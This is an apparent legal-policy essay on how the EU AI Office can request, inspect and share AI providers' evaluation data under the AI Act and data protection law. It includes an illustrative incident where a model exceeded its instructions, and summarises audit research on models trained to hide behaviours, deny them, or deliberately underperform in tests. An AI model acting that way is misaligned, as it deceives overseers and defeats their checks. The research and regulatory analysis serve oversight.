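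The Court of Justice ruled in February 2022, in case C-175/20, that the GDPR applied to the authority's request and that being a tax authority did not exempt it from the data protection principles. The authority had to settle its purpose by the time it collected the data and state it clearly. It could not collect personal data in a general and indiscriminate way, or collect any that was not strictly necessary for its purpose. The Latvian court therefore had to examine whether the authority could have used specific criteria to select particular advertisements. The request also could not cover a longer period than strictly necessary, and the authority had to show that it had tried to limit the amount of data.

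The Court did not prohibit large requests. A tax authority might need every car advertisement from a given period to find undeclared sales. But it must be able to explain why a narrower selection would not be enough, which is difficult if it never considered one. An open-ended demand for "all future test transcripts" would have the same weakness as the monthly deliveries in Latvia.

The second line of cases concerns company documents. In May 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook, now Meta, to hand over internal documents held by certain senior staff over several years. It was investigating whether the company had abused a dominant market position through its use of data and its Marketplace service. The Commission had not seen the documents, so it defined them by combinations of search terms, and the company had to produce whatever matched. Facebook objected that many of the terms were so common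 that they would catch large numbers of irrelevant documents, including private ones about employees' health and families.

The company asked the General Court to suspend the decisions in the meantime. In October 2020 the court's president suspended them only for documents that were unconnected with the business and contained sensitive personal data, until the Commission set up a special procedure for those documents. The Commission then amended its decisions to include a virtual data room.

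Under this procedure, the company identifies the documents that contain sensitive personal data and sends them separately from the rest. The Commission places them in a secure electronic room, where as few members of the investigating team as possible examine them in the presence of an equal number of the company's lawyers. The team selects the documents it considers relevant, and the lawyers can comment before any of them go into the case file. If the two sides disagree about whether a document is sensitive, the lawyers explain their reasons, and if they still cannot agree, the company can ask a director in the Commission's competition department to decide. Sensitive documents the team considers irrelevant stay out of the file, although a few officials will have seen them.

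On 24 May 2023 the General Court dismissed Meta's challenges in Cases T-451/20 and T-452/20. It examined only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged, rather than judging them as a whole, and presumed that the others were lawful. A company that wants to defeat a long request therefore has to contest it item by item. The court found the requests sufficiently reasoned, necessary and proportionate, and compatible with the right to privacy.

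Meta appealed, and on 26 February 2026 Advocate General Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that the Court dismiss both appeals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) summarises his view that the Commission must indicate what it is investigating and which infringement it suspects, but need not show at this stage that each document is relevant. The test is whether the Commission could reasonably conclude that the documents might help its investigation. A large number of irrelevant documents does not by itself make a request unlawful.

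Rantos also considered mixed documents, which contain personal data alongside other information. In his view, the Commission may request these without a virtual data room if they contain no sensitive data and its access is subject to strict limits. On that reasoning, the AI Office would not need a data room to request a test report that names the person who scored it, but it would need something like one to see a user's conversation about her illness.

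An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, and the judges were only beginning their deliberations when Rantos delivered his. The General Court's judgments stand unless the Court of Justice sets them aside.

### What "strictly" adds

The Meta cases are the obvious model for the AI Office, which is also part of the Commission. Orrick's law firm note *The EU AI Act* also draws lessons from competition practice about the Commission's new powers. But the competition regulation allows the Commission to request "all necessary information", while the AI Act's confidentiality rule requires strict necessity. If "strictly" adds anything to "necessary", some requests that would pass in a competition case should fail under the AI Act.

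In the Meta cases, the Commission also suspected an infringement, so the court could judge the documents against that suspicion. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information simply to assess compliance, without suspecting anyone. This makes a request easier to start but harder to limit. Almost any document about a model could help assess whether its provider complies with the Act as a whole, so a request that states only that purpose hardly limits which documents the Commission can ask for.

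Data protection law already has a workable definition. The Court of Justice held in 2021, in case C-439/19 on Latvian drivers' penalty points, that a measure is not necessary if other means that intrude less on people's rights could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. A safety regulator applying this test would compare its request with a narrower one. It would have to use the narrower request if that would answer the question equally well, but not if the answer would be weaker. This reading gives "strictly" some force without requiring the regulator to predict which document will matter.

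### Asking before seeing

Even with this definition, the regulator is at a disadvantage. It cannot know before reading the transcripts whether 30 will be enough or it needs all 1,000, while the company knows exactly what its file contains. The AI Act does not define "strictly necessary", so a company can dispute each item. A regulator that fears losing in court may then ask for too little, which would most benefit the companies with the most to hide.

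Courts judge a request by what the regulator could reasonably believe when writing it, so the request does not become unlawful because documents turn out to be useless. The regulator also states the purpose, and a well-chosen purpose can justify a broad request. Neither the Latvian case nor the Meta cases required an authority to know what a file contained before requesting it.

Evaluation data is also easier to select from than the documents in the Meta cases. Nobody had sorted the emails of Facebook's executives by relevance to a competition inquiry, so the Commission had to rely on search terms. An AI company's test records normally come with item-level results, so the regulator can ask for the scores first and use them to choose transcripts. This makes a staged request practical and a demand for everything at once harder to defend, since under the Latvian judgment it matters whether specific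 criteria were available.

The company makes the index, however, and a misleading index will steer the regulator away from the worst transcripts. The index also covers only the dangers that the company tested for. If nobody checked whether the model conceals its mistakes, the scores will not identify the runs where it did. A staged request therefore needs a way to look beyond the index, such as a random sample of runs that the company scored as safe.

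The more serious part of the objection is that a vague test does favour companies, mainly because arguing about it takes time. The Commission ordered Facebook to produce its documents in May 2020, and the Advocate General gave his opinion on the appeals almost six years later. Going to court does not automatically suspend a request, but the president's order in 2020 shows that a court can suspend part of one. Each extra stage gives a company another chance to dispute the request or answer late. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so even a short dispute can outlast the model in question.

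A regulator can reduce the delay by setting short deadlines for the early stages, which involve few documents and little personal data. It can also settle many questions beforehand. The European Commission says that before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the office was receiving information from providers of the most advanced models and holding technical compliance dialogues with them. Strict necessity should guide these informal questions too, since Article 78(2) refers to what authorities "request" and does not limit that to formal letters.

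### A three-stage request

Suppose that after the serious incident in the illustrative file, the AI Office asks the provider for "all evaluation data" in its first draft. The office would struggle to explain why it needed most of the file, and the draft includes no purpose that could justify the request.

In the incident, the model did things nobody had asked it to do while working with a command line, a tool for giving a computer typed instructions. The office could state that its purpose is to assess whether the provider has tested for and reduced the risk that the model exceeds its instructions when it works as an agent, as Article 55 requires. It could then divide the request into three stages. The results in the last column are invented.

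| Stage | What the office requests | What it leaves out | What justifies going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 of the 300 pages of documentation, on testing and safeguards; item-level results for all 1,000 agent tests, with the type of test, the settings and a code for each tester; the provider's account of the incident; a list of the other records it holds | All transcripts, names, trial records and user conversations | 24 of the 31 unsafe runs were among the 80 tests in which the model could use a command line |
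| 2 | 187 transcripts; the 3 user conversations in which the model used a command line, with names replaced by codes | 813 transcripts, 22 conversations, all testers' names and the trial | 4 transcripts that the testers had scored as safe show unsafe behaviour, and the same two testers scored all 4 |
| 3 | The names of the two testers, their scoring instructions, and 70 more transcripts of runs they scored | 743 transcripts, 38 names, 22 conversations and the trial | If the records still leave the question open, the office can test the model itself under Article 92 |

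The first stage contains little personal data, although the testers' codes probably count because the office could demand the key. The codes are worth including because they let the office see whether some testers scored more leniently than others. The documentation request leaves out the pages on energy use and on how the provider obtained its training data, because both can contain business secrets and neither would help answer the question about agents.

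The model behaved unsafely in 24 of 80 command-line tests (30%) and in 7 of the 920 other tests (less than 1%). This difference gives the office a specific reason, which it lacked when it began, to read the command-line transcripts.

The second stage covers 187 transcripts. The 31 unsafe runs show what went wrong, and the 56 safe runs from the command-line tests show what was different when the model behaved properly. The other 100 are a random sample of the 913 safe runs from the remaining tests, used to check the provider's scoring. If the provider had wrongly scored 26 or more of those 913 runs as safe, the sample would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one of them. The office should draw the run numbers itself from the list it received in the first stage, because the provider could otherwise pick its best transcripts.

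The request should ask the provider to replace any real names and contact details in the transcripts with codes before sending them, to avoid a dispute over whether the answer is complete. If one of the three user conversations mentions an illness, the office could read it in a virtual data room and put only the relevant part in its file.

In the example, 4 of the 100 sampled runs are unsafe. If the same proportion held for all 913, there would be about 37 unsafe runs that the provider had counted as safe, more than the 31 it reported. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate, but it is enough to question the provider's figures. The office now needs to know whether the two testers misunderstood their instructions or followed instructions that were too lenient, so it has good reason to ask for their names, but still not for the other 38.

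No stage of the request covers the novice trial, because the stated purpose concerns how the model behaves as an agent. The office may well want to examine the trial too, but it would have to state that purpose in the same request or another one. It could then start with the trial's design and each group's success rates before considering any individual's record.

Staging requests creates a risk that records will disappear between them. The AI Office's power to order data retention covers only AI systems, and Article 91 contains no equivalent for model providers. The list of records in the first stage offers some protection, because a provider that leaves something off it risks a fine for incomplete information, and one that later reports a listed record missing will have to explain what happened to it.

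The office does not have to use every stage in every case. It could reasonably ask for the 31 unsafe transcripts in its first letter, since it would be hard to assess the failures without reading them. If the model were still causing harm, the office could request all 187 transcripts at once and record that waiting for the scores would have left people exposed to that harm. A slower request that collects less data is not "just as effective" when the delay is dangerous.

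## Examining the material without taking copies

By the end of the three-stage request, the AI Office held 257 transcripts, and it has to secure each one, justify holding it and eventually delete it. It could have held fewer by reading some of them without taking copies, or by testing the model itself.

Reading data without copying it is still processing under the GDPR, because the definition of processing includes consulting data. An official who reads a user's conversation on the provider's screen therefore needs a good reason to see it. Afterwards, the regulator holds only the official's notes, so it has much less data to protect and delete, but also much less evidence to show a court.

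### Access up to the level of the provider's staff

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for access to general-purpose models. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

Under Article 2, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The Commission can ask to use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send inputs to the model and collect its answers. It can also ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its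 own employees, and may go beyond that. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, such as a daily limit too low for the number of tests planned.

When the Commission published a draft in March, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called the employee standard "inconsistent" and "provider-dependent" (PPC Land, 2026). It wanted the Commission to request only access that was necessary and proportionate to the evaluation's objectives, and complained that providers could not contest the terms before having to comply. The final text keeps the reference to employees but requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Together with Article 78(2) of the AI Act, this comes close to what the association wanted, although a provider still has to go to court to contest the terms.

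These powers cover the model, not the provider's files. To see old transcripts, the AI Office has to request them under Article 91, which obliges the provider to supply them. The office could accept less than a copy, such as supervised reading on the provider's computers, if the two sides agreed on the arrangements.

### The difficulty of getting access in 2026

Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. In April, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company restricted it to selected organisations. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without obtaining access, while the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI offered the Commission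 access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative.

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, further complicated by White House restrictions on foreign users. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

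A formal decision under Article 92 should shorten such disputes, because the Commission sets the type of access and the deadline. It would not remove obstacles like the American restrictions, since a provider could face a European fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it. The power belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so ENISA cannot use it on its own.

When journalists asked in May how the Commission would secure its access to a model that can help people break into computers, its spokesman gave no specifics. Article 78(2) requires adequate cybersecurity, so the Commission should have an answer before it connects to such a model.

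### Running its own tests

Testing through an API takes the least from the provider, because none of its existing records leave the company. The office can see how the model behaves now, using tests the provider did not choose, but it cannot learn whether the provider's testers scored their own runs honestly or what happened in the incident.

The office can keep personal data out of most tests by using fictional people. It might still receive personal data if the model repeats memorised details of a real person. In a test designed to provoke this, the office can record how often it happens and keep a few redacted examples rather than every answer.

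Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, the office has a 74% chance of missing it in 300 runs and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The decision requesting access can therefore specify a minimum speed and volume. Without these terms, a provider could comply and still leave the office unable to draw a conclusion.

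The office's transcripts show what the model did on a particular day. They are less useful if the provider has since replaced the model and nobody can repeat the test, so the office should record the exact version and ask the provider to keep it available.

Some information may reach the office as a live feed, such as alerts from a provider's monitoring system. Under Article 14(4) of the implementing regulation, the Commission defines the methods and duration of real-time sharing, and it may first invite the provider to propose alternatives. Setting a duration helps to satisfy strict necessity, because an open-ended feed would resemble the monthly deliveries that the Latvian tax authority wanted. Ordinary documents sent to the Commission carry a qualified electronic signature, which shows who sent them and whether anyone has altered them. A live feed needs an equivalent, or the provider could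 later dispute what it sent.

### Switching off the provider's logs

Whoever hosts a model can normally record every input it receives. A provider that logs the office's tests learns what the office is looking for, and the tests may end up in the training data of its next model, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that most proposals for secure outside testing protected the model's owner and neglected this risk to the evaluator.

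Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The March draft would also have let the Commission require the provider to remove such logging.

Once logging is off, the regulator may hold the only record of its tests. If the office says that the model deleted a user's files in run 412, the provider cannot look up that run, and its lawyers have to rely on whatever the office kept. If the office kept only a score, neither the provider nor a judge can check the claim. Data minimisation gives the office little reason to keep so thin a record, because the principle also requires adequate data and the provider's defence depends on the transcripts.

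If the office holds the only record, the provider can also challenge it more easily, by suggesting that the office altered it or left out runs that went well. The office can protect itself by giving the provider a cryptographic hash of each day's transcripts, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash reveals practically nothing about the tests but lets the office show later that the transcripts are unchanged. To prove that none are missing, the office could let the provider count the runs without recording their contents. A log of connection times and volumes would probably fall outside the "necessary" part of Article 2(3), and it would help the provider notice an intruder using the office's account.

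### Inspecting on the provider's premises

An official who visits the provider can read complete transcripts and ask a tester why a run counted as safe. The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU to examine the AI systems it supervises. For general-purpose models, the implementing regulation mentions only "internal access" and access to the hosting infrastructure. That might cover a desk and an account at the company, but it is hard to read as a right to enter and search. The Commission is evidently interested in working on site, because its *Call for participants* seeks experts' views on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

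On-site reading may expose more personal data than a well-drafted request for copies. If an official opens a folder of 1,000 transcripts to find the 30 she needs, she may see every tester's name and several users' medical problems. The provider can limit this by preparing the relevant records beforehand and giving the official a temporary account limited to them. The virtual data room from the Meta cases is a model for the most sensitive records.

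Without copies, the office depends mainly on the provider to prove later what its official saw. Her notes show only what she believed she saw. The provider keeps the originals and may have an interest in losing them, and the office has no power to order a model provider to retain records. Both sides could sign a list of the files the official read, with a hash of each, so that the office could detect whether the provider later produced a different version. But if the provider produces nothing, the office can show only that a file existed, not what was in it, so it should copy any record on which it expects to base a decision.

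### Inspecting weights and source code

An evaluator with access to the weights can study what happens inside a model while it produces an answer, or train it further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. The source code shows how safeguards work and whether they are switched on. Both can contain personal data, because the weights may encode memorised details about people and source code often contains the names of the engineers who wrote it.

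The regulator can do most of this work without its own copy of the material. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a provider can offer tools for examining the model's internals through an API while the weights stay on its servers. Holding a copy of the weights would make the regulator a target for thieves. A hash of the weights is enough to identify which model the regulator examined.

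### How much depth of access matters

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. With grey-box access, they also get limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. This makes rare behaviour easier to measure than counting how often it appears in repeated runs. With white-box access, they can examine and change everything inside the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability, because no one can try every possible input. Earlier work on audits supported the same conclusion. In one 2025 experiment, human teams with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

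In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them all not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if at least one guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format.

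Tools that read or altered the model's internal state raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more effectively not to confess, these tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat. On the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%.

White-box access may still be useful despite these results. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to make good use of its tools' output. They also did not test further training of the target model, which Charnock and colleagues consider one of the better ways to reveal hidden abilities. But the results weaken the case for demanding the weights first. If an evaluator can find as much through a richer interface, it is hard to justify requesting the weights as strictly necessary.

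A provider's public API may not let evaluators bypass the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply, so the Commission's decision should list such functions among those the provider must supply. The decision should also allow enough time. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can usually run their existing tests but not design new ones.

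### Computing inside a secure environment

The provider and the regulator can also send their confidential material to a computer that neither can look inside, and receive only the results they agreed on. The usual technology is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a signing key, and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the computer cannot read it. In a step called attestation, the chip also computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs a report of the hashes. Each party sends its material only after checking the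 signature and confirming that the hashes match those of the software it has agreed to. Both parties approve the code before it runs, and the enclave shuts down after releasing the result.

A party can keep parts of that code secret if the software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The arrangement fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against the users, or if the chip's secrets leak.

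In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for moving the data and computing. The team did not try to hide the model's architecture.

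Google DeepMind's pilot, announced in August 2026, was the first to use a company's real confidential model and an evaluator's real confidential tests. AVERI, an organisation that researches AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff could read the responses, so a regulator running the same tests would still hold transcripts.

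The computing overhead is below 5%, according to earlier measurements of the chips. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort. The pilot fell short of its design in two ways. First, Google could not rewrite all of its software with public components, so outsiders could not inspect some of the code, which AVERI accepted. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report on Google's own cloud. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud company, which in this case also owned the model under test. A regulator should insist on a different host, such as Microsoft in the 2024 rehearsal. The pilot also ran the model on a single chip, while the largest models need many connected chips.

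For the AI Office, the more interesting use may be analysing existing records. The research group EleutherAI let outsiders use OpenMined's software to study a training dataset without handing it over. A provider could similarly load its trial records into an enclave, and the office would send analysis code and receive tables.

The enclave proves which software ran, but not that the provider loaded all its records or the same model that its customers use. Checking the model is fairly easy if the office can compare hashes of the weights, but missing records are much harder to detect. Publishing results can add some protection. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran safety benchmarks on Llama-3.1 in an enclave and was designed to place signed results in a public registry, where neither side could quietly change them. But if the enclave erases the underlying records and the provider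 loses its copy, nobody can check the results against them.

### Results that reveal people

An enclave hides the records, but a table exported from it may still identify someone. A British government pilot with population data addresses this by adding random noise to each figure and hiding any result below 5 (Government Digital Service, *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing*, 2025).

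The noise is set using differential privacy, which limits how much one person's presence can affect what is published. The pilot set the limit, known as ε (epsilon), to 1, so adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For a simple count, the noise is larger than 3 in either direction about 5% of the time.

With this method, a true count of 61 successes among the novice trial's 200 participants would usually appear as a number between 58 and 64. The AI Office could still judge the success rate, but someone comparing two drafts could no longer conclude with much confidence that the participant who withdrew had succeeded. Each additional table weakens the protection, so the office and the provider should agree on the list of tables in advance.

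Hiding small numbers is riskier in a safety inquiry. If three novices completed a step towards making a pathogen with the model's help and none did without it, a rule that hides every count below 5 would remove the main finding. The office would need an exception for such results, perhaps reading the three records in the secure environment. Figures about the model, such as the 24 unsafe runs in 80 command-line tests, need no added noise, which would only make them less accurate.

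### Experts who do the examining

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out any of this work. Under Article 3 of the implementing regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, or had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts declare their interests and must remain independent throughout. A provider can raise concerns, but to have an appointment ended on that basis, it must "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

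Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to appoint experts. It can choose them through a public call, which may produce a standing list for later cases. It can also use a procedure under the EU's financial rules or directly appoint members of the scientific panel. The panel already had a chair and vice-chair by November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Article 78(2) applies to these experts with the necessary adaptations, whether or not they are processors under data protection law. This supports reading the provision as binding the Commission when it supervises models, since it would be strange if the Commission's agents had stricter duties than the Commission.

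The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. The expert must also keep sensitive information available to the Commission, which matters most when the provider's logging is off. In that case, an expert who deleted the test transcripts to comply with Article 78(2) would destroy the only record, so the expert must first hand the transcripts to the Commission. Knowledge is harder to hand over or delete than files, so someone who has studied one company's safeguards may use what they learned while testing a competitor, even if they took no files.

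### Receiving copies

Taking copies gives the regulator the most freedom. It can reread a transcript when a new question comes up, have a second person check the scores, and show a court the document itself. But it also takes on all the duties of holding the material, including keeping it secure, deleting it and, for personal data, answering requests from the people concerned.

A less obvious risk arises when the regulator analyses the copies. A common alternative to reading thousands of pages by hand is to have another AI model grade the transcripts. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-FACETS* that using a grading model on an outside company's servers means sending the text to that company, and that the GDPR requires a data processing agreement if the text contains personal data. The regulation for EU institutions has an equivalent rule. The AI Office has a further problem,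 because the grading company might be the provider or one of its competitors. The office can avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

In practice the office would combine these methods. It could handle the first two stages of its request, and a separate inquiry into the novice trial, as follows.

| Part of the file | How the office examines it | What the office keeps |
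|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | Reads the 187 transcripts on the provider's servers and runs new command-line tests through an API | Copies of the 35 unsafe transcripts, hashes of the other 152, and full transcripts of its own tests |
| Testers | Studies coded scores, and interviews particular testers only if the scores look wrong | Coded scores and signed notes of any interviews |
| Novice trial | Runs agreed analysis code in an enclave | Success counts with added noise, and the code |
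| Incident report | Reads the 3 relevant conversations in a virtual data room | Redacted extracts |
| Model documentation | Receives the 120 relevant pages | The 120 pages |

The weak point is the 152 safe transcripts. The office's claim that the provider mis-scored 4 of 100 sampled runs depends on the other 96 being safe, which a hash cannot show. If the provider might dispute the figure, the office should copy the whole sample. It would then hold 131 transcripts instead of 187.

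## Using the evidence for another purpose or passing it to another authority

A transcript that the AI Office obtained to check whether a model exceeds its instructions may also show that a user committed a crime, or that the model gives out real people's medical details. The office then has to decide whether it may use the transcript for the new purpose, and whether it may give it to an authority that can act on it. Both decisions depend on whether the transcript contains personal data, company information or both.

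### The compatibility test

Purpose limitation prohibits only incompatible reuse of personal data. Article 6(4) of the GDPR and Article 6 of the 2018 regulation for EU institutions list the same five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which the authority collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
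- the nature of the data, particularly whether it concerns health, other specially protected matters or criminal offences
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The list is not exhaustive, and an authority has to weigh the factors together. In *Digi*, a 2022 case about a Hungarian internet provider that copied customer records into a test database, the Court of Justice held that the factors reflect a need for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one. The new use must also stay within what people could legitimately expect.

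Suppose the AI Office wants to check whether the model gives dangerous medical advice by reusing the three user conversations it obtained through its request. This reuse is probably compatible with the original purpose. The two purposes are closely linked because both concern the safety of the same model. The users should suffer no consequences, since the office is assessing only the model, and it has already replaced their names with codes. However, one conversation mentions an illness, and the users never chose to deal with a regulator, which both weigh against reuse. Reuse would probably not be compatible if the office wanted to find out which users had broken the provider's terms of service.

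Sending data to someone else is also further processing, so the sender must apply the same test, and the recipient needs its own legal ground for receiving the data. When the AI Office sends personal data to a national authority, Article 9 of the 2018 regulation also requires the authority to show that it needs the data for a public task. If the office sends the data on its own initiative, it must show that this is necessary and proportionate.

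An authority does not have to apply the compatibility test if the person consents or if a law provides for the new use. That law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important interest, such as public security or the prosecution of crime. Under the GDPR, a national authority can rely on EU or national law. The 2018 regulation mentions only EU law, so a national statute does not exempt the AI Office from the test.

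### Information that names nobody

The compatibility test does not protect a company whose secrets are in the file. For AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, Article 75a(8) does, by allowing information obtained through the office's new powers to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. According to a recital in the text on EUR-Lex, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Two Commission teams investigating the same chatbot may therefore be unable to use each other's evidence.

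No equivalent rule applies to the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in Articles 91 and 92. The limits come from the confidentiality duty in Article 78, and probably from principles that the Court of Justice developed in competition cases. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court held that the Commission could not use information from an inspection for purposes other than those stated in the inspection order, but could open a new inquiry to check something it had found by chance. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's competition requests as evidence, but could treat it as a reason to open their own inquiry and gather evidence under national law.

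If the courts apply these principles to the AI Act, an official who learns something unexpected from a document can act on that knowledge even when the document has to stay in the original file.

### Routes in the AI Act

The AI Act provides several routes for passing on evidence. The Omnibus added two, rewrote one and left the others alone.

| Provision | What can move, and to whom | Main conditions | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
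|---|---|---|---|
| Article 75(3) | Information about a general-purpose model, from the AI Office to a market surveillance authority | The authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it and has tried to get it | Unchanged |
| Article 75(1a) | Serious incident reports, from the AI Office to the authority where the provider or its representative is based | The information is relevant | New |
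| Article 75a(7) | Findings from monitoring AI systems with outside experts, from the AI Office to national authorities | The recipient is a relevant competent authority | New |
| Article 77 | Information held under the Act, from a market surveillance authority to a body that protects fundamental rights | The body needs it for its mandate | Rewritten |
| Article 78(4) | Whatever other rules allow authorities to exchange | Another rule provides the right or duty to share | Unchanged |
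| Article 78(5) | Confidential information, from the Commission or a member state to a foreign regulator | Necessity and a confidentiality arrangement | Unchanged |

Under Article 75(3), a national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request for information it cannot get from a model's developer. For example, an authority investigating a recruitment tool built on another company's model may be unable to find out why the tool ranks older applicants lower because the developer will not explain how it tested the model. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires the office to supply, without delay and within 30 days, any information it considers relevant. The authority must then keep the information confidential under Article 78.

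Thirty days may be too short, because the AI Office asked for only 120 of the 300 pages of documentation in the illustrative file. If the answer is in the other 180, the Office has to get them from the provider first. Keeping requests small makes it harder to help other authorities quickly. The route will also be of little use before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

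The new duty to pass on incident reports covers only "relevant information". The national authority may need to know what the model did, when, and how many people it affected, but it will seldom need all 25 user conversations.

Before the Omnibus, Article 77 let bodies such as equality authorities and data protection authorities ask companies directly for documentation that the AI Act requires, in connection with the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Now they ask the market surveillance authority, which must give them access without undue delay and must obtain the material from the company if necessary. The new wording covers "any information or documentation" and no longer mentions high-risk uses, so it may include a test report that the market surveillance authority already holds.

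It is unclear whether a national body can use Article 77 to obtain evidence from the AI Office. The Omnibus gives the office the role of a market surveillance authority for the systems it supervises, which suggests that the body can. But the office may use its information only for the purpose of the AI Act, which suggests that the body cannot if it wants to enforce a different law, such as the GDPR. The better reading is probably that sharing under Article 77 serves the AI Act's purpose, because the Act itself provides for it. This argument is much weaker for evidence about general-purpose models, because the office does not act as a market surveillance authority for them.

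Article 78(3) protects information about AI used in policing, border control, immigration and asylum. National authorities and the Commission must consult the authority that supplied the information and the body using the system before disclosing it, if it was exchanged confidentially and disclosure would endanger public or national security. They may not exchange sensitive operational data. Where a police or immigration authority built the system itself, its documentation stays on that authority's premises, and only officials with the right security clearance may see it (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

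According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, paragraph 4 preserves authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. It does not create a new right, so an authority needs another legal basis to share a transcript. Paragraph 5 allows sharing with foreign regulators, but only in accordance with international and trade agreements.

### What data protection authorities have asked for

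Before the AI Office received any enforcement powers, the European Data Protection Board noted in its *Statement 3/2024 on data protection authorities’ role in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that the Act established no clear coordination between the office and data protection authorities, although a general-purpose model may contain personal data. The Board called on the Commission to agree with these authorities on how to cooperate, under the EU principle of sincere cooperation, which requires public authorities to assist each other.

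The statement relied on a 2023 judgment about the German competition authority, which had found, in a case about abuse of market power, that Facebook's data collection broke the GDPR. The Court of Justice held that a competition authority may make such a finding but may not depart from a data protection authority's decision on the same conduct, and must consult that authority if in doubt. The judgment deals mainly with consistent interpretation of the GDPR and gives little guidance on whether one authority may hand another a company's confidential test reports.

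In January 2026, when the Omnibus was still a proposal, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* recommended that the AI Office coordinate closely with national data protection authorities whenever the systems it supervises pose risks to privacy. As safeguards for Article 77, it recommended that data protection authorities keep their existing power to question companies directly, and that market surveillance authorities answer requests without undue delay and act only as a contact point, without judging whether a request is necessary or proportionate.

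The final text adopted the deadline, and a recital confirms the direct powers. But the Omnibus does not explicitly require market surveillance authorities to let the requesting body decide what is necessary. They grant access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", which include necessity, so a reluctant authority could probably dispute a request. The Omnibus also does not specifically require the AI Office to share evidence about models with data protection authorities.

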